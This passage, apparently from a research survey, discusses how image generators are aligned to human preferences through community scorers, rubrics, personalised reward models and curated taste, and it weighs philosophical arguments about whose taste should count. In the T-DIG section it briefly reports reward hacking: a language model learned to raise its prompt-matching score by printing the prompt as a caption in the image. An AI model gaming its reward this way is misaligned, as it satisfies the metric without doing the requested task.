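| HPS v2 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| CLIPScore | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| The scorer's base model, untrained | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |

HPS v2 did little better than chance for the Kenyan organisation of people of short stature. Ignoring ties, it ordered about 51% of picture pairs as the lead did, while the Community Scorer matched the lead on about 68%. This fits the idea that a general score of attractiveness doesn't measure what these communities care about. The Community Scorer ordered about 75% of pairs correctly in the US, but only about 61% for the Kenyan organisation of people with vision impairments.

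The best existing metric was LLaVAScore, which uses a language model to rate how well the picture matches the prompt. The Community Scorer beat it for all three communities, but none of the differences was significant after correction for three tests (p = 0.19, 0.08 and 0.03, against a threshold of about 0.017). According to the paper's abstract, the scorers do significantly better than widely used metrics, but the tests show a significant advantage only against the untrained base model, which did no better than chance. With about 100 test pictures per community, the tests could easily have missed a real advantage over LLaVAScore.

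Part of the difficulty is that a person's ratings change. The lead for people with vision impairments rated some pictures again six months later. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.54 between the lead's two sets of ratings and 0.24 between the scorer and the lead. In several of the cases the researchers examined, the lead had lowered a rating after noticing an error, such as an implausible guide dog. A scorer trained on the first ratings would have learned to overlook the same errors.

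### Filtering out poor pictures

A developer could use a Community Scorer to check pictures before users see them, without changing the generator. The researchers simulated this by keeping only pictures with a predicted rating of 4 or 5. They then compared the result with the lead's actual ratings, counting 4 and 5 as good and 1 and 2 as bad.

Between 20% and 50% of the bad pictures passed the filter, depending on the community. The untrained base model let through 95% to 100% of all pictures, so the scorer removed a lot of poor representation. But it also removed 10% to 31% of the good pictures, which the lead would have approved.

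Suppose that half of a generator's pictures are good and half are bad. At the least favourable ends of both ranges, the filter would keep 69 of every 100 good pictures and 50 of every 100 bad ones, so about 58% of the pictures users saw would be good. At the most favourable ends, about 82% would be good. The developer would have to pay to generate extra pictures to replace the rejected ones, but users would see better pictures on average.

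These figures apply only to pictures that people had already screened for offensive content. The researchers warn that they have not tested the scorers as detectors of extreme harm. A developer who removed the manual screening would need a separate check for the blindfolds and pointed ears.

### Whether one lead can represent a divided community

In this design, the scorer learns only the lead's view, even though a community's members may disagree. Consulting members first doesn't remove this problem, because the lead still has to interpret what they said. One member might want pictures that emphasise independence while another wants pictures that show people getting help, and the lead's ratings could favour one preference without anyone noticing.

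The researchers reply that the lead rates images as a representative of the community, and so has an authority that an anonymous contractor lacks. In the Kenyan project on vision impairment, the organisation represents more than 3,000 learners at 250 schools and colleges. The work began with a workshop for 16 people with vision impairments, after which the lead's team consulted more than 50 members on trips to urban and rural schools. By the end of three months, the lead could state the community's priorities clearly: pictures should show learners with their hands correctly placed on their devices, sighted and blind students working together, and a variety of school activities.

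This is a serious reply, because a contractor in another country would be unlikely to know that hand position matters. But the consultation was about real photographs, so it didn't settle how to weigh the flaws of generated pictures, such as a respectful classroom scene with a badly drawn braille machine. The lead would rate that picture highly, but some members might not. The researchers report no ratings by anyone else in the three communities, so the results show how well each scorer predicts its lead's ratings, not those of other members.

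Other evidence suggests that members of a community would often disagree. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, held workshops with blind and low-vision people in the UK and with residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. Participants judged whether pictures of objects from their own culture were fit to show to the public, and disagreed about 33% of the pictures. Members of a community may disagree even more about how to portray people than about how to portray objects.

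The researchers could measure the problem by asking 20 other members to rate 50 of the pictures. They could then compare the lead's ratings with the members' average and see which pictures the community disagreed about. If the lead agreed with most members about as often as they agreed with one another, the objection would be much weaker. If members split into two groups with different preferences, the organisation could decide whether to train two scorers or discuss the disputed pictures again.

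### Written rubrics instead of ratings

Johnson and colleagues used their workshops to write rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria for judging a picture. Of the 27 participants, ten were in the UK, nine were from Tamil Nadu and eight were from Kerala. They discussed two objects per community, such as a guide cane or a mridangam (a South Indian drum). The researchers then turned the participants' comments into five to ten criteria per object. A picture counts as appropriate only if it meets all the criteria for its object.

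The rubric for a guide cane requires a long, straight stick with white sections and a tip at the bottom. It rules out crooked handles, wooden walking sticks and candy-cane stripes. Participants explained that most people who use walking sticks are sighted, so a picture that confuses the two leaves out something distinctive about blind people's lives. When the researchers asked a language model to write a rubric for a braille notetaker, the model included a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person.

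Anyone can read a rubric and dispute a line in it, whereas a Community Scorer returns only a number. The two designs also handle disagreement differently. Participants disagreed about whether a guide cane could have red reflective tape, so Johnson and colleagues left tape out of the rubric, and a cane passes with or without it. If there had been a single lead, that person's opinion of red tape would have affected the ratings. Leaving out contested criteria prevents one side from imposing its view, but it also limits the rubric to what nearly everyone accepts. The researchers, not the participants, made the final selection.

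A rubric also leaves little room to excuse a fault. The Kenyan lead would rate a respectful classroom scene highly despite an imperfect braille machine, but the picture would fail under an all-or-nothing rubric for that machine. Failing the picture may be right for a catalogue of assistive devices but wrong for a brochure about inclusive schools.

Johnson and colleagues' rubrics matched the participants' majority opinion on more than 80% of the workshop pictures. This estimate is optimistic because the researchers had written the rubrics using the same participants' comments on the same pictures. They then generated 50 new pictures of each object with five generators. One researcher and GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, each judged the new pictures against the rubric.

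| Object | Appropriate, by the researcher | GPT-4o agreed with the researcher | Agreement from always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o's agreement of 78% to 88% is not much evidence of skill, because most of the pictures were inappropriate. A program that rejected every picture would have matched GPT-4o's agreement for the saree and beaten it for four other objects, as the last column (calculated from the first) shows. GPT-4o is still more useful than such a program, which would never find a good picture. GPT-4o did well with guide canes, where good and bad pictures were more evenly balanced, but it recognised only 22% of the appropriate pictures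 of the board game.

GPT-4o had the most trouble with shapes and arrangements. It agreed with the researcher 98% of the time about whether a cane was white, but only 39% of the time about whether the dots formed valid braille. Newer language models may do better, and a developer could leave the difficult criteria to people.

A developer could also reward a generator for meeting a community's rubric, much as Ban and colleagues rewarded theirs for "yes" answers about the prompt. This would be risky with GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o approved 17% of the racing boat pictures, while the researcher, who comes from Kerala, approved none. If the developer rewarded only pictures that passed the whole rubric, every rewarded picture would be one the researcher had rejected.

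## Fitting a model to one user or to one team's taste

A Community Scorer gives a picture the same rating no matter which community member asked for it. When members differ in taste, a developer can instead score pictures separately for each user. Training a whole reward model for every user would take far more comparisons than most people would be willing to make, so researchers train most of the model on many people's choices and fit only a small part to each user.

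### Shared features and personal weights

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, set out a general method. A shared network φ (phi) turns a picture x and its prompt into a short list of numbers, called features. Each user u has a list of weights w_u of the same length, and the user's score is the weighted sum

`r_u(x) = w_u · φ(x) = w_u1·φ_1(x) + w_u2·φ_2(x) + …`

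Suppose there are only two features, vividness and stillness. The picture of the country road with the poppies has a vividness of 0.8 and a stillness of 0.3, and the picture of the empty road has 0.2 and 0.9. Ana likes vivid pictures, while Ben likes still ones and slightly dislikes strong colour.

| | Weights | Score, poppies | Score, empty road | Chance of choosing the poppies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
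| Ana | 3 and 1 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 77% |
| Ben | −1 and 2 | −0.2 | 1.6 | 14% |
| Average of their weights | 1 and 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 43% |

The last column shows the probability the Bradley-Terry model gives for the two scores. The averaged weights get Ana's preference wrong and greatly understate Ben's.

During training, the program learns φ and every annotator's weights together, so the dataset has to record who made each choice. For a new user, it freezes φ and fits only that user's weights. This is logistic regression, a standard problem that it can solve reliably with little data.

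Suppose Ben is new and the program starts him on the averaged weights, which give him a 57% chance of choosing the empty road. When he chooses it, the program takes the difference between the two pictures' features, multiplies it by the probability it had given to the picture he rejected (0.43) and by a step size, here 1, and adds the result to his weights. His weights become 0.74 and 1.76, and the predicted chance rises to 65%. This one choice can't show whether Ben likes stillness or dislikes vivid colour. To find out, he would have to compare pictures that differ only in stillness or only in vividness.

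The possible gain from personal weights depends on how much people disagree. In the earlier example of two groups with strong and opposite preferences about the road, a system without information about the user does best by always showing the poppies, which matches the user's choice 58% of the time. A system given each user's favourite can reach 90%, the rate at which people in either group chose their favourite. If everyone had the same taste, personal weights would bring no gain and might need more data to reach the same accuracy.

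Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound on the error. As in the earlier sampling arithmetic, more answers from the same annotators can't remove all of the error.

They tested the method on text, with simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 measurable features, such as the length of an answer. After ten comparisons from a new user, the method correctly predicted 70.5% of that user's other choices, compared with 62.6% for an ordinary reward model. Fitting personal weights to the ordinary model's features raised accuracy only to 62.9%. That model was trained without distinguishing between annotators, as was HPS v2, so adding personal weights to HPS v2 might also help little.

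*Personalize at Test Time* applies the same formula to pictures, using real people's choices from Pick-a-Pic. A language model labelled 50,000 pictures for about 512 visual attributes, such as art style and mood, and a second network compressed these into 50 features. The personal scores correctly predicted about 77% of the choices held back for testing. For one group of users, personal weights reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a single set of weights shared by everyone. The gain is substantial, but every user in the test had made more than 60 comparisons, which is a lot to ask of someone who wants only one picture.

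### How much 15 ratings can tell

*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) introduces PAMELA, a dataset designed for this question. It contains about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 pictures, with 15 users rating each picture. About 200 people took part and rated 365 pictures each on average. The pictures came from FLUX.2 and Nano Banana, so most should be free of the defects that made many comparisons in the 2023 datasets easy.

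Their predictor uses a network instead of the weighted sum above. The network combines the picture, the prompt, facts such as the user's age and nationality, and an embedding learned for each user during training. A new user has no embedding, so the program has to construct one.

1. The new user rates some pictures.
2. The program averages the embeddings of those pictures, counting higher-rated pictures more.
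3. It finds the five training users with the most similar averages.
4. It blends those five users' embeddings and uses the result for the new user.

The ratings therefore place a newcomer somewhere among the 156 people in the training set, and a newcomer whose taste is unlike any of theirs has no good match. Also, if all the ratings in step 2 are positive numbers, even a disliked picture pulls the average slightly towards itself, so the result depends partly on which pictures the newcomer saw.

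Maerten and colleagues tested the predictor on 27 new users. It predicted which of two pictures a user had rated higher 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, the best pooled score in the test. Its accuracy depended on how many ratings each new user gave.

| Ratings from each new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5 | 63.7% |
| 10 | 63.8% |
| 15 | 66.3% |
| 20 | 65.1% |
| 25 | 65.1% |

The personal score did slightly worse than HPSv3 with five or ten ratings, beat it by two points with 15, and beat it by less than one point with 20 or 25. Twenty-five ratings should reveal at least as much about someone as 15, so some of the peak at 15 is probably chance. The researchers also appear to have chosen 15 using the same test users who produced the headline result, which would make the two-point gain optimistic.

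This gain may come from the predictor's training data rather than from knowing the user, because the predictor, unlike HPSv3, was trained on ratings of pictures from the same two generators. Maerten and colleagues also trained a version without user embeddings and tested it on new users in PAMELA and two older datasets. It averaged 71.9% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for the full version, which used embeddings built from those users' ratings. The researchers suggest that the version without embeddings relies more on users' age, gender and similar facts.

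A cleaner test uses only pairs of pictures on which two users disagreed. A pooled score gives both users the same answer, so it is right for only one of them and its accuracy is 50%. The personal predictor reached 61.4% for users whose ratings it had trained on and 55.2% for new users, so it captured some individual taste, but not much for new users. Some of the errors involve pictures that the user rated almost equally. When the researchers removed near-ties from the main test, accuracy rose to nearly 80%.

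### From a personal score to a picture

*Personalize at Test Time* keeps the generator's weights fixed and changes the starting noise to raise the user's score, much as the audit of stereotypes did with pooled scores. Its pictures won 63% of comparisons with those from an unpersonalised generator.

Maerten and colleagues changed only the prompt, not the noise or the generator. A language model wrote 20 variations of the user's prompt, FLUX.2 drew them, and the variation whose picture had the highest personal score became the starting point for the next round, for up to five rounds. Six people from the training set then compared the results. On a scale like the one used to rank chess players, pictures optimised for the person judging them scored 1065, those optimised for one of the other five scored 1038, and unoptimised pictures scored 1016.

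Those ratings imply that people preferred their own version to the unoptimised picture about 57% of the time, and to a version made for somebody else about 54% of the time. Nearly half of the improvement over the unoptimised picture therefore did not come from personalisation. Pictures optimised against HPSv3 scored 959, below the unoptimised ones. So a developer with good ratings of recent pictures might improve on HPSv3 for most users before personalising anything.

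A developer can also tune the generator itself. *Personalized Preference Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2025), as Maerten and colleagues describe it, combines direct preference optimisation with an embedding of the user's preferences. A model that takes both pictures and text produces this embedding. In the loss given earlier, the tuned generator's error would then depend on the user as well as the picture and the prompt. Ana's choices would teach the generator to draw poppies when it receives her embedding, without making poppies more likely for Ben.

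This approach avoids searching through noise or prompts for each picture. But the developer has to repeat the training for every new generator, whereas the other two methods work with a new one immediately. Changing the prompt doesn't require access to the generator's weights, so it works with commercial generators that users can reach only through a website.

### Letting the user say what should vary

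A system can also serve different tastes without predicting them, by offering varied pictures and letting the user choose. Many generators offer little variety. A user who asks for four pictures of a road may get four nearly identical ones.

*T-DIG* (Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026) lets the user say how the images in a set should differ. In the study, one participant who was shown pictures of people at a table with laptops and books wanted the camera angle to vary, while another wanted to see people doing different things. A language model turns such a request into several prompts, and an unchanged image generator makes images from them. The user can then accept the set or ask for another change.

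The researchers trained the language model with GRPO, using a reward based on how much the pictures differ in the requested respect. The Vendi score V estimates how many truly distinct pictures a set of K contains, and the reward rescales it to run from 0 to 1:

`D = (V − 1) / (K − 1)`

Four pictures that form two identical pairs count as two distinct pictures, so D is 1/3. On requests from the study, Qwen-Image's ordinary sets averaged a D of 0.12, or about 1.4 distinct pictures out of four. T-DIG raised this to 0.38, or about 2.1.

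Fifty-eight participants used the system and submitted 405 requests. On average, they rated the variety of its pictures 3.95 out of 5, and 89% found asking for variations more useful than accepting the default set. About half complained that the variety slider was badly calibrated, and the system often failed to vary the camera angle.

Other people then compared T-DIG's sets with those from other methods. They judged T-DIG's set more varied, and at least as close to the prompt, in 57% to 83% of comparisons with ordinary sampling, depending on the generator. But none of the outside methods received the user's request, which gave T-DIG an advantage in varying the right thing. A fairer comparison is with the same language model before training, which did receive the request. T-DIG met the same standard in only 48% to 58% of those comparisons, and some of the rest were ties. Much of the benefit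 therefore comes from asking the user and passing on the answer, which a developer could do without training anything.

T-DIG needs no history of the user's choices, so it works for a new user and can follow someone whose wishes change from one picture to the next. However, the user has to notice what is missing and put it into words. Ben may know that he dislikes every road on the screen without knowing that the colour is the problem. T-DIG helps by suggesting things to vary, but a score learned from his choices wouldn't require him to know why he dislikes the roads.

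### What a personal score costs the user

The most obvious drawback is the initial work required of a new user. *Personalize at Test Time* reduces it by splitting a user's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal deviation, with a penalty that keeps the deviation small until the user's choices support a larger one. A new user starts with roughly the average taste and gradually moves away from it. This is sensible, but people with unusual taste start furthest from what they want and have to make the most choices to get there. Maerten and colleagues describe a system called ViPer that uses written comments instead of ratings. New users comment on a few reference pictures, and a language model extracts their preferences from the comments.

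A record of which pictures someone likes could reveal private facts, such as their religion or what kinds of bodies attract them, and the fitted weights may reveal some of this even after the developer deletes the pictures. Barreto and colleagues point out that personal weights are small enough to train away from the developer's main computers. If the user's phone did the training, their comparisons could stay on it, but a generator on the developer's servers would still need the weights or prompts based on them.

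The case for collecting personal details such as age and gender is weak so far. When Maerten and colleagues left them out but kept the user embeddings, accuracy for new users fell only from 70.6% to 70.3%. These details may matter more in the version without embeddings, but the researchers didn't test a version that lacked both. Using them can also lead the model to misjudge a user's taste. When the researchers optimised pictures for different age groups, those for younger users came out more saturated, so the model's first guess for a 20-year-old who likes muted colour would be based on other people's taste.

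A personal score can also hold users to their early preferences. Suppose Ben's generator has learned to show him only still, muted roads. All the pictures he compares now have about the same vividness, so his choices provide almost no evidence of whether he still dislikes strong colour. He could come to enjoy it without the score ever changing to match. Barreto and colleagues warn that personalised language models could reinforce people's existing opinions and create "echo chambers". Seeing similar country roads repeatedly is a milder harm than political polarisation, and a developer could reduce it by regularly including a few pictures that the score would not have chosen.

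Finally, personal weights can only change how much each shared feature counts. If two pictures have the same values of φ, every set of weights gives them the same score, so Ben's choices can't teach the model to prefer one over the other. For example, if the 50 features describe only style, colour and mood, no weights can capture a blind user's preference for pictures in which a student's hands rest correctly on a braille machine.

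The original annotators also influence the features that do exist. *Personalize at Test Time* trained each of its 50 features to track its own visual attribute and to give higher scores to pictures that Pick-a-Pic users preferred. A user with the opposite taste can have negative weights, but the features still come largely from what Pick-a-Pic users liked in 2023.

T-DIG has no personal weights, but an older pool of annotators still influences it. Its training prompts come from the HPS v2 dataset, and its reward includes a penalty when a picture scores lower on HPSv3 than the generator's ordinary pictures for the same prompt. Khanuja and colleagues added the penalty because, without it, the language model learned to raise the score for matching the prompt by having the prompt printed inside the picture as a caption. But gloomy or blurry pictures also score lower on HPSv3. If someone asks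 for a range of moods and the pictures average three points below the ordinary ones, the penalty is 0.15, a large part of the 0.35 to 0.40 that T-DIG typically gets for variety. The reward therefore gives the language model an incentive to keep the moods cheerful.

### A deliberately narrow pool

FLUX.1 Krea instead gives every user images that match one team's taste. Krea AI, which makes image-generation tools, developed the model with Black Forest Labs, the developer of FLUX, and they released it in July 2025. The announcement, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, calls the model "opinionated" and presents it as a way to avoid the oversaturated "AI look".

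According to Guo and colleagues, the team argued that averaging people's preferences produces a compromise that makes nobody happy. The earlier road example supports only part of this argument. The pooled score matched none of the annotators, but a generator tuned heavily on it would still have given most of them the road they wanted. Averaging often satisfies a majority but does little for the minority.

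Krea also found that public preference datasets encouraged symmetry, soft textures and bland composition, according to *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, a summary by the machine-learning software company Weights & Biases. The team got better results from fewer than a million carefully selected pictures than from larger collections of mixed quality. ScriptByAI's *Free AI Image Generator That Actually Makes Images Look Human*, an outside review, reports that the labelers understood the look the team wanted.

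Annotators who share a goal can provide a clear signal with much less data, because their choices don't cancel out as the mixed pool's did. The small size of the pool also matters less, because the annotators need to represent their own taste rather than the public's.

FLUX.1 Krea did best of the FLUX versions in Guo and colleagues' test of requests for blur, gloom and other unfashionable qualities.

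| Generator | HPSv3 score, ordinary pictures | Drop when asked for unfashionable qualities | Match to those requests on BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Krea | 12.1 | 4.4 | 0.950 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 12.2 | 3.2 | 0.893 |
| DanceFlux | 13.9 | 1.1 | 0.813 |

FLUX.1 Krea moved furthest from the polished look and matched the requests best. Its ordinary pictures also scored almost as high on HPSv3 as FLUX.1 dev's, so it followed unusual requests with little loss of conventional appeal.

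The comparison can't show whether a narrow taste leaves users freer than an average one, because the two models also had different starting points. FLUX.1 Krea started from a raw version of FLUX, while DanceFlux started from FLUX.1 dev, which had probably already been through some aesthetic tuning. Guo and colleagues suggest that the raw starting point, lighter tuning or the more specific taste could explain the result. To separate these explanations, somebody would have to tune the same raw model twice, by the same amount, once on Krea's choices and once on a pooled score such as HPSv3.

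A better argument for an openly chosen taste, which doesn't depend on that experiment, is that users know about it. Most people who used Stable Diffusion had no idea that LAION's aesthetic predictor had helped to shape it. Someone who picks an "opinionated" generator at least knows that it has a particular style and can choose another. But they can't tell from that label who the annotators were or which pictures those annotators rejected, and the label is little use to someone whose employer or phone offers only one generator.

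Krea released its later generator, Krea 2, in two versions, including a raw checkpoint it recommends for further tuning. A studio with enough of its own preference comparisons could tune that checkpoint to a different taste. Krea also plans models that learn each user's aesthetic preferences, so it doesn't regard its own taste as right for everybody.

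## Whose preferences have a claim to be served

An annotator who picks the empty country road over the one with the poppies could be guessing what the developer would like, reporting something about the picture, or voting on what the generator should draw. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers rarely make clear which of these they want. Yet the choice affects whom they should recruit, what they should ask, and whether they may overrule the result. Coyne's paper is a philosophical one about language models, but the same distinctions apply to pictures.

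### What an annotator's choice is for

Under Coyne's extension model, annotators apply the designers' beliefs or preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge, so they should answer as the designers would. A designer who disagrees with an annotator's choice has no reason to keep it.

Under the evidence model, an annotator's choice gives the designers a reason to change their minds. The choice can be evidence of a fact, such as whether a hand has six fingers, or of what a community believes or likes. Annotators can provide evidence of a community's taste because they are good at recognizing it, or because they belong to a representative sample.

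Under the authority model, annotators give designers a reason to act because of who the annotators are, even if there is no correct answer to find. Coyne compares such a pool to a "mini-legislature". The pool has this authority only if it is a random or representative selection of the population, and probably only if the designers also consent to its decisions.

The table applies these models to the choice of a pool. The sizes follow from the sampling arithmetic given earlier, not from Coyne.

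| What annotators provide | Who should be in the pool | How many are enough | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the developer's taste | People who can reproduce that taste | One may do | Noise |
| Evidence about a fact | People able to notice the fact | A few careful people | Mostly noise |
| Evidence about a population's taste | A representative sample, or good detectors of its taste | Enough for a precise estimate | Part of the answer |
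| Authority to decide | A random, representative group | Enough to represent the population | A conflict to settle fairly |

A small group can judge factual questions reliably. If five annotators each spot a defect correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 94% of the time. Questions of taste may have no correct answer, in which case a majority vote can't make the group more accurate.

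Fifty labelers ranked pictures for HPS v2. That is more than enough people to extend one team's taste, but they were a weak sample of the public's taste. They also had no mandate to decide for the public, because nobody selected them to represent anyone, and a larger pool from the same annotation company would not have had one either.

Coyne also describes what goes wrong when developers mix the models. Rejecting applicants who disagree with the researchers, as the ImageReward team did, makes sense for extension but defeats the purpose if annotators are supposed to represent other people. Vague instructions cause "fragmentation", in which some annotators guess at the developer's wishes while others give their own opinion. HPS v2's request for "universal and personal aesthetic appeal" could easily have this effect. Coyne suggests fragmentation may partly explain the low agreement in many datasets.

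A third failure is misattribution of responsibility. A developer might keep only the annotators who share its preferences, then tell the public that its generator follows human preferences. If people complained about the pictures, the developer could blame "human preferences" for choices that were largely its own.

Evidence and authority can support each other. A jury's verdict, for example, deserves respect both because juries tend to find the truth and because the court picked the jurors at random. Extension and authority can't support each other, because annotators whom the developer has selected for agreement have no independent say.

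Coyne chooses among the models by asking what makes an answer right. Annotators should supply evidence of the right answer when it is independent of opinion, and evidence of a community's views when those views set the standard, as with offensiveness. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and nothing settles the matter, either extension or authority may be appropriate. Coyne favours extension for a language model's tone, arguing that outsiders have no standing to demand a say in the style of a company's product. This argument is less convincing for image generators, because style is a large part of what users want and the people in the pictures may have an interest in how they look.

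### The user who wrote the prompt

The user knows what the picture is for and is the one affected if it is bad. Guo and colleagues argue that people increasingly use generators as tools, so a generator should extend the user's agency. A generator tuned to average taste instead serves an "imaginary, abstract person". Similarly, most photographers would return a camera that brightened every overcast sky, even if surveys showed that people like sunshine.

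A prompt contains only a few words, so it leaves many features of the picture unspecified. Someone who types "a doctor", for example, has not chosen the doctor's race. The user may also want something that harms other people, such as a degrading picture of a classmate.

A developer can learn some of what a user wants by asking them or by looking at their past choices. Possible harm to other people limits the user's claim but doesn't remove it, because most choices about light, colour or composition harm nobody. The user's claim is therefore strongest for features they asked for that mainly affect them.

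### The majority of users

When a prompt doesn't specify a feature, the generator still has to draw something. If 60% of users like strong evening light and 40% like a grey sky, defaulting to evening light disappoints fewer people, and those who want grey can ask for it. Coyne notes that majority rule is the usual starting point for settling disagreements, particularly when people vote on many issues and those who lose one vote can win another.

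Users' tastes in pictures may be correlated across features. Suppose there are ten open features, and on each one 40% of users dislike the majority's choice. If the minority is a new random group each time, only about one user in 10,000 loses on all ten, but if it is always the same people, 40% of users do. Tuning makes this worse, as in the earlier example, where a choice with a 58% win rate ended up in 96% of the pictures.

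The majority has a good claim to set a default as long as the generator reliably follows requests to depart from it. A defender of majority rule can argue that defaults are easy to change, and a user who wants a grey sky can often get one by asking. Changing a default is less easy for users who can't name what they dislike, or whose generator draws evening light even when they ask for grey.

### The people in the picture

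Pictures influence how others treat the people they show. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* gives an example from Kenya, where some people consider it unimportant to educate young blind people because they have limited job prospects. Pictures of blind people studying and working can help counter that belief. Blind people are also more likely than others to notice when a picture gets their equipment wrong or makes them look helpless.

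Turning this claim into a veto would be dangerous. Politicians would like to forbid caricatures, and a religious community might object to any critical picture of its leaders. A generated student is also not a real person who can consent, so members of the group have to speak for the student, and they may disagree.

These objections matter less if the group sets only the default. Users could still ask for a critical or unhappy scene, but a user who typed only "a blind student" would get a picture in line with the community's wishes. The group's main interest is also in how pictures show its members overall, because thousands of pictures of lonely blind children can make loneliness seem normal for blind children, even if a single picture may do little harm.

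### The wider public

Most people who see a generated picture did not ask for it. They come across it in an advertisement, a schoolbook or a news feed, and the same generator may have made hundreds of other pictures they saw that week. Guo and colleagues worry that if every picture is flawless and cheerful, pictures will no longer reflect reality. The public could reasonably want a say in how generated pictures look, as residents do in the look of a street they share.

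However, the public is large and poorly defined, and it never sees many of the pictures because they stay on the user's computer. A generator also serves people in many countries, and a panel from one country would have no obvious right to choose colours for the others. If the public could vote on style in general, unusual art would probably suffer.

Limiting the public's claim to features whose effects build up across many pictures avoids most of this. Those features include who appears as a doctor but not the sky over one user's country road, although a generator that made every sky sunny might eventually raise the same concern.

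### The developer

The developer's claim rests partly on ownership. Coyne argues that companies' interest in their reputation, and perhaps in free expression, extends to the style of what their models produce. A magazine, similarly, may choose its look without a vote. Someone also has to answer for harm, and Coyne points out that a developer that has handed its decisions to annotators may seem less responsible for the results.

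A magazine's readers can easily see its style and buy another, while users of an image generator may not know that it ignores some requests, or may have no alternative. Guo and colleagues object that developers can quietly rule out pictures to protect themselves from lawsuits or bad publicity, which leaves users no opportunity to dissent. A developer can also be responsible for what its generator produces without imposing its own taste, just as a newspaper can be responsible for its letters page without writing the letters.

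Developers could answer part of this objection by stating their taste openly, as FLUX.1 Krea's developers did. But D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), who examined documents OpenAI has published since 2017, concluded that developers disclose too little about training on human feedback for outsiders to judge how well deployed systems serve different views. A developer that relies on its right to choose a style should disclose which style it chose.

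Zhi-Xuan and Carroll (2024) reject aligning AI with the preferences of the user, the developer or humanity as a whole. They propose standards that fit a system's social role and are agreed on by everyone with a relevant stake. This is helpful for image generators, because one used as a private sketchbook and one that illustrates school textbooks should probably follow different rules for drawing doctors. Their proposal leaves open how much say each party should have in the agreement.

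### Whether some people judge pictures better than others

The arguments so far count one person's taste as much as another's. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume explains why that seems plausible and why few people fully believe it. He first sets out the view that "all sentiment is right", because a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself. On that view, if one person finds a picture beautiful and another finds it ugly, neither is mistaken.

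Hume replies that people forget this principle when the difference is large. Anyone who called John Ogilby, a minor poet, Milton's equal would seem as wrong as someone who thought a molehill was as high as a mountain. Hume's explanation is that certain qualities in objects naturally tend to please or displease, and that some people notice them better than others.

Hume illustrates delicacy, the ability to detect slight qualities, with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other detects a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is empty and an old key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom. Hume's ideal judges have delicacy along with practice, good sense, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice, and their joint verdict is his standard of taste.

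HPSv3's entry test used professional artists' answers, on the similar idea that an artist who notices a wrong shadow can point it out to everyone else, just as the key in the barrel showed that Hume's wine tasters were right. But Hume also recommends looking at a work more than once, because a "flutter or hurry of thought" confuses the first impression, and HPSv3's fastest recorded votes took about a second.

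In Hume's story, emptying the barrel proved the wine tasters right, but no such check can prove that the image of the empty road is better than the one of the poppies. Hume's other test is lasting admiration, such as Homer has had for two thousand years, and no developer can wait that long. One of Hume's own rankings has also failed this test. He thought it as absurd to call John Bunyan the equal of the essayist Joseph Addison as to call Ogilby the equal of Milton, but Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* has long outlasted Addison's essays with most readers.

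*Distinction* (Bourdieu, 1984) offers a reason why cultivated people make such mistakes with confidence. Bourdieu, a French sociologist, reports surveys in which preferences in literature, painting and music closely followed people's education and, to a lesser extent, their social origin. He concludes that "taste classifies, and it classifies the classifier". The apparently natural gift for seeing beauty is largely a code that some people learn from their families and schools.

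In his account, people with this training can enjoy a picture's form for its own sake, while working-class viewers more often expect a picture to serve a purpose and judge it by whether it does. Asked about the country road, a trained viewer might consider the brushwork and a working-class viewer might ask what the picture is for. Neither has misunderstood the question. Bourdieu's *Classes and Classifications* (1979), an extract from the same book's conclusion, adds that these habits are unconscious. Telling annotators to be neutral will therefore probably not remove them.

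This is a problem for pools like ImageReward's, where nearly everyone had been to college. *label from Somewhere* (2026) similarly criticises alignment in general because developers often treat annotators as interchangeable, which hides the influence of their social position. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) add that performance thresholds miss the contextual expertise that socially sensitive judgements need. For example, a test written by artists would not identify an annotator who knows where a blind student's hands belong on a braille machine.

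Bourdieu's evidence only partly refutes Hume. Someone may have learned to notice bad shadows at an expensive school and still be right about them. The surveys also come from France in the 1960s, so the strength of the link could differ elsewhere. But they do weaken the case for letting trained judges choose between two faultless pictures for everyone. Artists deserve extra weight when they can show others what they noticed, but in choosing between the roads they are one group with its own taste.

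### Whether a generator should share human taste at all

Helliwell (2024), in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, argues that people should not want AI to fully share human aesthetic values. She is supporting the philosopher Martin Peterson's view that AI should match some human values but not every human preference.

In her episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, Alice Helliwell explains that a system that only gave people what they already liked would leave no room for a painter like Van Gogh, whose value people recognised late. She compares such a system to a chatbot that flatters its users. Generated images might also have value that people haven't looked for. Some artists, for example, deliberately pursued the weird shapes and misplaced features in early generated pictures. Vlaad (2026) similarly describes artists who exploit a system's biases to produce an aesthetic quality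 Vlaad calls misalignment. Extra fingers are among the things annotators most reliably reject, so ordinary preference training removes some of the material these artists worked with.

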